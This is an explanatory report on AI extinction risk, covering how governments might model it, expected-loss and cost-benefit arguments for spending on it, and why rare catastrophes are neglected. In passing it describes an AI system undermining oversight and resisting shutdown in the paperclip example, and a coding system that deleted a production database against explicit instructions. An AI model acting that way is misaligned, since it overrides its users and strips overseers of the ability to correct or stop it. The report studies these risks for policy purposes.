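# AI extinction risk in government planning and public communication

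## What extinction risk, modelling and risk communication mean

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to the death of every human. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, traces the fear of uncontrollable machines back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing. The risk became a political issue in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and other prominent people signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to take the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025). New warnings in September 2026 brought the subject back into the news.

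Governments already model pandemics and nuclear accidents. Whether they should also model AI extinction risk depends on how good the evidence is, how large the loss would be, and what they could learn from a model. Whether warnings of extinction change what people think or do is a separate question, since a risk could be worth modelling even if warnings about it had no effect. Psychologists and pollsters supply most of the evidence on how people respond to such warnings.

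### Kinds of risk

Extinction risk is the narrowest of the terms in use, and means the chance that every human being dies and no more are born. But Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) note in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND Corporation study for the US government, that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, though a population of that size might still recover.

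Existential risk is a wider category than extinction risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a threat of "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or of the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential. He sorts risks by scope, from one person to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible to crushing. On this scale, a fatal car crash is personal and crushing, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential catastrophe is crushing and affects almost every future generation. Extinction is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently, reaches the height of its technology in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it in good condition and later ruins its prospects.

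That definition rests on a judgement about which futures are worth having, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that its meaning is not completely clear. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* avoids this judgement by defining "existential risk" only as the potential for human extinction, so an American official and a philosopher can mean different things by the term. The wider sense, which covers extinction and any collapse or disempowerment from which humanity never recovers, is the one to keep in mind.

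Global catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster that kills or harms people on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. The threshold for such a disaster is subjective. Willis and colleagues discuss a paper for the United Nations that sets it at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza of 1918–1920 meets that threshold, but so does heart disease, which kills more than 20 million people every year and isn't listed as a global catastrophe. The definition must therefore include an unstated condition that the event is new or sudden. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, uses a higher threshold, the collapse of modern civilisation, and classifies these risks by severity, regardless of probability.

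Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The term does not specify how many people would die. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also distinguish active loss of control, in which the system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

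Other definitions are looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety group Apollo Research, cite the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They say loss of control in this sense has arguably already happened, because a coding system wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The incident would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues propose a scale instead. "Deviation" covers mishaps that cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a US national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great harm that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in extinction.

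Some invented cases show where the notions come apart.

| Case | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pandemic kills 80% of people | No | Only if the survivors never recover | Yes | No |
| Machines rule permanently and nobody dies | No | Yes | Yes, if harm without deaths counts | Yes |
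| A sect uses an obedient AI system to make a virus that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An AI system cripples one country's power grid, and engineers need months to stop it | No | No | No | Yes |

The pandemic would leave about 1.6 billion people alive. Nobody can predict whether they would rebuild, and Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how humanity would fare after a collapse of civilisation. An official could immediately call the pandemic a global catastrophe, but it might take centuries to learn whether it was an existential one.

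Permanent rule by machines is clearly an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but it falls outside the American legal definition and does not meet a threshold of 10 million deaths. A planner who counts only deaths would miss it. Willis and colleagues avoid this problem by also assessing damage to ecosystems, to economies and governments, and to human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings.

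### How AI is said to be able to kill everyone

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction describe two routes. In the first, developers build a system far more capable than people, and its aims differ from those they meant to give it. Brookings illustrates this with Bostrom's story of a machine told to make paper clips, which takes resources from every other activity and comes to treat people as a threat because they might switch it off. Bengio and colleagues write that such a loss of control would require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In the second route, the system does what it is asked by someone who wants a weapon. The usual example is an engineered virus. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out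 that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners break a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *Disaster risk assessment*, an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes an assessment as an analysis of all three together. The hazard is the harmful event. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines exposure as the presence of people and assets in places prone to the hazard. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to the hazard.

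If a river has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding in any year, 10,000 people live on its flood plain, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of dying in a flood, the average is two deaths a year. A warning system that cuts the chance of dying to 1 in 500 lowers the average to 0.2, although the river floods as often as before. This is the usual calculation of probability times loss, with the loss split into how many people are exposed and how badly the event would hurt them.

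Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies the same formula to AI. Everyone is exposed, but the hazard is harder to identify. Benthall argues that if someone uses AI to design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and if an AI system sets off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the bombs. He concludes that people who fear these outcomes should be at least as agitated about public health and disarmament as they are about AI.

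The point holds for vulnerability, because vaccines and disease surveillance would help no matter who or what designed the virus. But AI still affects the risk, since a tool that makes such viruses easier to design makes the hazard more likely. And if an AI system seizes power for its own aims, the system itself is the hazard. Benthall treats that case separately and asks what would make humanity vulnerable to it. He thinks this is a question more for social scientists than for people who test language models.

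### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Scientists know the odds of some hazards fairly well. They estimate from the geological record and telescope surveys that an object about 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, strikes the Earth roughly every 100,000 years, and one about 3 kilometres across, with global effects, every 10 million years. Willis and colleagues report these figures but give no similar estimate for AI. No AI catastrophe has happened from which to calculate a frequency, and they found little rigorous modelling to use instead.

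AI extinction risk is an example of deep uncertainty, also called Knightian uncertainty, which means that no agreed probability is available. Nuclear war is another example, with estimates of its chance this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022) observes that cost-benefit analysis has techniques for harms whose probability analysts can state with reasonable confidence, but that the analysis is much harder when they cannot. He includes runaway AI among the hard cases and warns that leaving out catastrophes because they can't be quantified can seriously skew the result.

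Willis and colleagues distinguish low confidence from low probability, so that "we do not know" is not heard as "probably not". By low confidence they mean only that the best current understanding could easily change. Bostrom makes a similar point with a cave. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it happens to be empty. This is fair, but it does not settle how much a government should spend on such a risk when there are many others it cannot rule out.

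Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, argue that the possible futures are too many and too uncertain to reduce to a manageable set of scenarios, so one can judge only how plausible each story is. Analysts who specialise in deep uncertainty are more hopeful. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, describes how they run many models side by side, look for measures that hold up across them, and revise as they learn. Experts have still put probabilities on AI extinction, but there is disagreement about how much weight those numbers deserve.

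### What counts as serious modelling

A government can model a risk in this sense without using equations, and five features show how seriously it has taken the risk. The first is a named scenario, precise enough for two analysts to agree on whether it has happened, such as "a 300-metre asteroid lands in the North Atlantic" rather than "something hits us from space". The second is a causal pathway from the opening event to the deaths, including the points where someone could intervene. The third is a range of probabilities, which may be very wide. The fourth is an estimate of what particular measures would change, such as how many more of these asteroids a new telescope would find in time. The fifth is an official who is responsible for acting on the answer. A risk's place on a risk register, a government's list of the emergencies it plans for, does not by itself show how many of these features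 are present.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of those 12 ended in extinction. The researchers concede that their filter may have favoured extinction scenarios because the cost of extinction is simple to calculate.

Willis and colleagues deliberately did not assign probabilities to AI risks because they judged the evidence too thin. They argued that a pathway without numbers still shows which steps people understand and where a measure might interrupt it. This approach seems right for deciding what to investigate first, but it is less helpful to a finance ministry that must choose between AI and pandemic influenza.

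Congress had asked for more. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 6 Domestic Security*, the law calls for estimates of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, including likelihoods and consequences. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate the assessment. A duty to coordinate an assessment is weaker than a duty to act on one, though the same act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians.

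People can model a risk without believing that it is high. Governments study asteroid strikes that they expect once in 10 million years. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist who finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than AI doom still examines how AI might wipe out humanity, and concludes that it would not be easy. Modelling can lower an estimate of the risk. If extinction would require six unlikely steps in a row, that is a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

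### What risk communication is for

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a danger between those who study or manage it and those whom it might harm. It can aim to inform people by giving them a more accurate picture of the danger, to persuade them of a view, such as that reducing AI extinction risk deserves public money, or to mobilise them to act, for instance by writing to a legislator or joining a march. Each aim needs its own test. A quiz can show whether readers understood a leaflet, but not whether they agreed with it, and readers who agreed may still not have acted on it.

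Willis and colleagues describe a chain from information about a hazard to perception of the risk, then willingness to act, and finally action. People's experience, temperament and neighbours all affect how they see the risk. Trust, money and competing motives can then keep that perception from leading to action. A family may think a flood likely and still do nothing because it expects the authorities to build a wall or cannot afford to move.

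So a message can succeed at one aim and fail at another. A careful leaflet on asteroid odds can inform its readers and rightly leave most of them unworried. A frightening film may lead people to protest while giving them a false idea of how the danger works. The 2023 sentence included no probability or mechanism, so readers could learn little from it except that its signatories were worried. It was more effective as persuasion. By September 2023, as Bareis and colleagues record, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning to the European Parliament. But repeating a warning does not amount to acting on it, and a poll that finds voters worried does not show that any of them will take action, such as writing a letter.

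## The argument from expected loss

The usual case for spending public money on AI extinction risk rests on expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Its premises are that the chance of AI killing everyone is not negligible, that the loss would be immense, and that governments can lower the chance or at least learn more about it. The conclusion is that the risk merits public money, as floods and epidemics do. People who reject the conclusion mostly dispute the numbers used to reach it.

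Even a very small chance of extinction carries a large expected loss. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that agencies infer such figures from what people pay for bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that rate, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, or about 118 years of national output, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $3.3 billion. Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI are often tens of thousands of times higher. Whether those estimates are credible is a separate question, but the expected loss would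 be large even if they were far too high.

The size of the loss is less certain than it looks. The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks to one person at a time, and nobody could pay 118 years of output. The total makes sense only as a way to value small reductions in a shared risk. Even then, the argument fails if the reductions cost too much, and estimates differ most on that cost.

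### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from a 1% risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000). Jones estimates that if the danger is ten to twenty years away, this could justify spending 5–10% of income every year, before any adjustment for how well the spending works. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

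Jones then builds a model to find the best level of spending. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, and then faces a single chance of extinction. Without safety spending the chance is 1%. Money can remove at most half of it, and an outlay equal to one year's output removes half of that removable part. Returns diminish, so that after an outlay of *s* years' output the remaining risk is

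0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^*s*.

The person discounts the future by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. The figure drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation as large as today's population.

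Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones later told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the right amount but that it was far above present spending.

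The $100,000 figure is calculated correctly, but a hand check contradicts the percentages. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 a person at today's incomes and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of what it costs. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model values a life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of ten years' income. With matching units, the baseline gives no reason to spend anything, since even the first dollar buys only about 41 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are doubtful too.

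This weakens the argument less than one might expect. Jones's baseline is a pessimistic guess that spending a whole year of American output, about $28 trillion, would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. If $5 billion of research and inspection could achieve a tenth of that reduction, it would return more than a hundred times its cost.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make such a case with the methods that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to put the combined chance at about 1.85% over the next decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

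Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they assume, cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, a low value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance, the benefit is still $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 points, which they think more likely, the benefit would be more than five times the cost.

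The argument depends on the estimate that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The support for this figure is a thought experiment in which readers imagine many worlds that fit what we know of ours. The claim is that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 points. The two calculations cover different dangers, but a twentyfold gap in what the same money buys shows how little anyone knows about the cost of reducing such risks.

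The package is also mostly about disease. AI research and governance account for at most $10 billion of it, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they did no more than make another Covid-19 less likely. So a government could accept the whole package without learning much about AI. But the AI spending can be justified separately. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion needs to lower the chance of catastrophe that decade by only about 1 in 65,000 to break even.

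### What future lives add

Apart from Jones's figure of 29.5%, these calculations count mostly or only the lives of people who already exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction also prevents all the lives that could have followed. He thought most people would disagree. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10 million billion lives lie ahead. Reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

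Shulman and Thornley reply that this argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have to cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out. They note that Bostrom and the American judge Richard Posner, who applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in a 2004 book, had both noticed a similar implication. They suggest counting future people only as far as living citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild.

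They add that governments would lose little safety by stopping there, because the best measures are also the cheapest and later ones achieve less. Suppose engineered germs have a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape and cut the total risk to 0.5%. If early detection then halved the chance that an escape would end civilisation, the total risk would fall by only another 0.25 percentage points.

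Some philosophers would leave future people out of the calculation. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody suffers from never being born. Parfit contrasted this with the total view, which counts every worthwhile life. Bostrom's calculation fails on the person-affecting view, but Shulman and Thornley's does not, because the deaths of 8 billion living people are bad on any view. However, if future lives count for nothing, a disaster that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 95% of people, and a planner has little reason to model extinction as a separate class.

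Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive, at perhaps 3–5% a year. This gives strange results when applied to lives over centuries. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh points out that at a 5% rate, Christopher Columbus's life counts for more than the lives of everyone alive today. A high rate removes most of the value of distant generations, but it has much less effect on the value of preventing a danger expected within ten years. Even at 7%, Shulman and Thornley's benefit shrinks only by half.

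### Losses without a ceiling

Uncertainty about rare events, like counting future people, can make an expected loss enormous. Analysts have limited experience to learn from, so they know a good deal about ordinary years and almost nothing about the worst that could happen. When the economist Weitzman (2009) built that ignorance into his model in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the distribution of outcomes acquired a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases.

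If each disaster in a series does ten times as much harm as the one before but is twenty times rarer, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is only five times rarer, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit. In what he called the dismal theorem, Weitzman proved that fat tails, where probability falls slowly as harm increases, can produce this unlimited growth when people value extra consumption more and more as their consumption approaches zero. There is then no limit to what they would give up today for a little more security in the worst future.

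To get a usable answer, an analyst has to put a ceiling on the loss. Weitzman did so by valuing civilisation as a whole in much the way economists value a statistical life, and found that the answer depends heavily on the value chosen. Under his formula, if civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per head, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to escape a 0.5% chance of its end. If it is worth 100 times, which is close to ordinary estimates for a single life, the share falls to 33%, and data from ordinary years can't show which value is right.

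Weitzman was writing about climate change, though he listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable threats. He felt that climate was the worst of them but admitted this was little more than intuition. He worried less about asteroids, whose odds astronomers know fairly well. The odds of an AI catastrophe are less well known, which makes AI closer to his climate case.

His fellow economist Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The probability distribution must have a very fat tail or people must be very averse to risk, and ruin must be infinitely bad. Under those conditions, he noted, people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the odds of it hitting were one in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be very expensive.

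Nordhaus also observed that the theorem does not include policies. If nothing can stop the very largest asteroids, they should not affect what a government spends, however much they add to the expected loss. This is a good reply, and it applies to AI, because an official needs to know how much a measure would change the risk and cannot learn that from the size of the expected loss. The loss is also finite if one counts only people now alive. But Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. He pointed out that when an analyst makes the loss finite by setting a limit on it, the answer depends on where the limit is set.

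Nordhaus's asteroid resembles a puzzle that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a vast reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks this is almost impossible, so the mugger raises the reward until its value multiplied by the tiny chance of receiving it exceeds the money in the wallet. Anyone who always follows expected value has to hand over the wallet. Critics say that people who warn of AI extinction are playing the same trick on governments.

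The charge of Pascal's mugging is fair against an argument that multiplies 10 million billion future lives by a millionth of a percentage point. It is much weaker against a 1% risk to people now alive, since people accept paying to insure against a 1% chance of fire. A subtler version of the charge is that, even if the danger is real, anyone who wants a grant can claim that their project cuts the risk by one in a million, and nobody can prove otherwise. The best protection is to ask which step towards disaster the project would block, and to compare it with rival projects whose backers can make the same claim.

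### Several catastrophes and one budget

Governments also face more than one threat of this kind. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one is worth the cost when considered alone.

A hypothetical country faces five threats. Its people would give up 25% of their income to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 22%. Each project is worthwhile on its own, yet all five together would cost 110% of income. The problem arises well before income runs out, because each project leaves people poorer and makes the next sacrifice hurt more. The value of removing one threat also depends on the others. For example, protection from a pandemic is worth less to people who will probably die in a nuclear war anyway.

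The interaction hardly matters for small programmes, such as $10 billion each for AI safety and asteroids. It becomes serious when advocates ask for several per cent of national income, as Jones does. A finance ministry would then need estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war on a common scale, which is a reason to model AI alongside the other risks.

### The lives AI might save

The argument so far covers only the dangers of AI. If AI also cures diseases, stopping it would mean more deaths from those diseases. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. In his model, without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10%, and in some versions the death rate halves, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

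The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number that Jones calls gamma. When gamma is close to 1, people keep gaining a good deal from each doubling of income. When it is 2 or 3, they soon have nearly all the benefit that money can give them.

| Gamma | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
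|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With gamma at 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%. Longer lives change the result because, like the danger from AI, they can be measured as a change in the chance of dying. A person who might die from AI or cancer can trade one risk against the other, but extra consumption compensates poorly for either.

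Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who advocate a halt, argue instead in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks", such as those of nuclear power. They concede that a halt would give up some benefits of AI, but judge the alternative worse. In Jones's model with gamma at 2, a 10% risk is too high if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if it doubles the human lifespan. People who agree on the probability of extinction can therefore disagree about a halt because they expect different medical benefits from AI.

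Jones, however, considers only two options, adopting AI at once or never adopting it, and he notes that society might do better to wait until research has lowered the risk. In an extension of Jones's *AI Dilemma* that allows for such a pause and for faster growth from sources other than AI, that growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, so anyone who cares whether humanity continues will want a lower limit on acceptable risk than his.

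Concern for the future can also favour taking more risk. When Jones gave more weight to future generations, the acceptable risk fell if AI brought only wealth, but rose above 90% if AI also lengthened lives, because all those generations would live longer. Few people would accept a risk that high, which is a good reason to distrust the model when the stakes are this large.

### What it is worth to find out

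All these calculations are about spending money to reduce the risk. Modelling the risk is a separate expense and costs far less. Economists measure its worth as the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to be with the information than without it.

Suppose that extinction would mean losing 100 years of output, and that a policy costing one year of output would halve the risk of extinction. Officials think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%, so the average is 2.55%. If they adopt the policy without learning more, it saves an expected 1.275 years of output (half of 2.55% of 100 years). Subtracting the policy's cost of one year leaves an expected gain of 0.275 years.

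Now suppose officials can learn the true risk before deciding. If it is 5%, the policy saves 2.5 years of output and costs one, for a gain of 1.5. If it is 0.1%, the policy would save only 0.05 years, so they don't adopt it and lose nothing. Each result is equally likely, so the average gain is 0.75 years, compared with 0.275 if they adopt the policy without knowing. Knowing the risk is therefore worth 0.475 years of output, which for the United States would be more than $13 trillion.

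No real model would be worth that much, because none could reveal the true risk with certainty. A study that identifies the right figure 80% of the time would be worth 0.23 years of output, half as much as certainty. If its result is 5%, officials should estimate the risk at about 4% and adopt the policy. If its result is 0.1%, they should estimate the risk at about 1.1% and not adopt it. A study that is right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because officials would adopt the policy whatever the result. Even after a result of 0.1%, they should still estimate the risk at just over 2%, which is high enough to justify the policy.

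| What officials learn first | What they do | Average gain, in years of output | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adopt the policy | 0.275 | – |
| The true risk | Adopt it only if the risk is 5% | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| A result that is right 80% of the time | Adopt it only if the result is 5% | 0.505 | 0.23 |
| A result that is right 60% of the time | Adopt it either way | 0.275 | 0 |

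Real studies lose value in other ways too. The answer may come after the decision, or ministers may ignore it. The policy might not halve the risk, and a model that is wrong about the policy's effect could lead officials to buy the wrong protection. Even so, a study that is right 80% of the time but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guiding the decision would be worth over $6 billion on these invented figures, far more than a team of analysts costs. The case for paying the analysts depends on whether a model of AI extinction could ever be accurate enough to change what a government does.

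## Why governments underprepare for rare catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley estimate that the United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars more on preventing catastrophes and the benefits would still exceed the costs, under rules it already applies to road safety. If they are even roughly right, something other than costs and benefits explains why it doesn't spend more. Most of the evidence about possible explanations comes from floods, epidemics and terrorism, where researchers can compare what governments spent with the results.

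### What counts as neglect

A government neglects a risk when it spends less on it than its own cost-benefit rules would justify. This depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, not on total spending. A country that spends billions on flood defences may still neglect floods if another dollar would prevent several dollars' worth of damage. Spending nothing to guard against exploding stars isn't neglect, because no useful protection exists. A government overreacts when the last dollar it spends prevents less than a dollar's worth of harm.

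The test is hard to apply to AI because the rules require a probability and, as Farber warned, work poorly when nobody can supply one. Alasdair Phillips-Robins has proposed amending Circular A-4, which tells American agencies how to weigh costs and benefits, to explain how to evaluate policies that bear on catastrophic and existential risks. A separate executive order would require agencies to report on such risks. Without this kind of guidance, an agency can leave AI extinction out of its analysis and break no rule, and anyone who accuses it of neglect has to supply their own estimate of the risk.

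### Benefits that go to other people

Andrew Leigh took up the question of why societies spend so little on survival in his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, which he gave as an Australian minister and the Australian Treasury published. He writes the problem as an inequality:

MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*)

*M* is the effort put into reducing the risk. The marginal social benefit (MSB) is the value to everyone of a little more effort, and the marginal private benefit (MPB) is the value of that extra effort to whoever pays for it.

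Human survival is a global public good, which is economists' term for a benefit that nobody can be shut out of. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's people could pay $5 billion for a cut in extinction risk worth $100 billion to the world as a whole. If the benefit is spread evenly, its own citizens receive only $1 billion, which is less than the cost, so the country keeps its money even though the world would have gained twenty times what it spent. The country can also hope that another will pay instead.

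Free-riding on other countries' preparations explains the behaviour of small countries better than that of large ones. Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and still found that the benefits of their proposed package of preventive measures exceeded its cost. A government that rejects measures worth funding for its own citizens' sake can't justify this by saying that other countries would also benefit.

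Future people are a second group who would benefit without paying. Leigh observes that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue for damages, so their interests count only as far as living people care about them. He accepts that this matters only to someone who gives weight to lives that have not begun. It matters even less for a danger that may arrive within twenty years, because most of the people prevention would save are already alive and many of them can vote. Future people's lack of political influence therefore explains the neglect of very slow threats better than it explains the neglect of AI risk.

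Then there are the companies and states that gain from the dangerous technology itself. Leigh lets the probability of extinction, *p*, depend on the stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and the stock of defences, *D*. It rises with *A* and falls with *D*, and effort can work through either:

d*p*/d*M* = (∂*p*/∂*A*)(∂*A*/∂*M*) + (∂*p*/∂*D*)(∂*D*/∂*M*)

Governments can reduce the risk by limiting dangerous capabilities, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, or by building up defences, for instance by monitoring waste water for new germs. Left to the market, capabilities grow faster than defences, because a company can sell a more capable AI model, while much of the value of a safeguard goes to the company's rivals and to the public. Its owners would die in an extinction like everyone else, but they collect a large share of the profit and bear a tiny share of the danger.

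Polluters are in a similar position, but governments regulate them. The gap between private profit and public danger gives the state a reason to step in and does not explain why it would fail to. An explanation also has to assume that governments want the capability too, for growth or for an advantage over rivals, or that they gain little at elections from preventing a disaster.

### What voters reward

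The best-known evidence on elections comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. It then measured how the vote for the president's party changed within each county as spending there changed, after allowing for national swings.

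Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on their votes. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over three years, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

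Yet preparedness was the better investment. Counties that received more preparedness spending later suffered less damage, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar saved $7.37 within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in all. The standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for the total, still well above a dollar. These figures are averages, and the next project would probably do less good than those already built, but unless it did far less good, governments would still be spending too little.

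Why voters behave this way is less clear. If they simply had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have won more votes than earlier spending, but it did not. Nor did voters reward especially large projects, or projects that began and ended within one president's term, when there was little doubt about who was responsible. They did reward money paid directly to individuals. Relief that went to a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than spending on levees. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so it remains unclear whether voters would reward preparedness if the money were paid directly to them.

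Voters may also not know what preparedness achieves. A later study in *Political Behavior*, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), suggests that people oppose preparedness policies because they lack information or are mistaken about the policies' advantages over relief, not because they lack experience of disasters. This finding is more hopeful because a government can supply information. Healy and Malhotra's data provide tentative evidence that doing so can work. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a well-publicised local programme called Project Impact. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the vote share of the president's party was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties could account for that.

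### Events that nobody remembers

People can learn from floods because floods recur, but some disasters are too rare for anyone to learn from. In the tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture by each adding one more animal, but they can see the grass thinning and agree on limits. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) describes a different failure, in which people misjudge and mismanage a catastrophe because it almost never happens.

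He names three causes. The first is the unavailability heuristic. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example of an extinction to recall. The second is mass numbing, the tendency for concern not to grow in step with the number of deaths. The third is underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or prison sentence can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because no court would be left to punish it.

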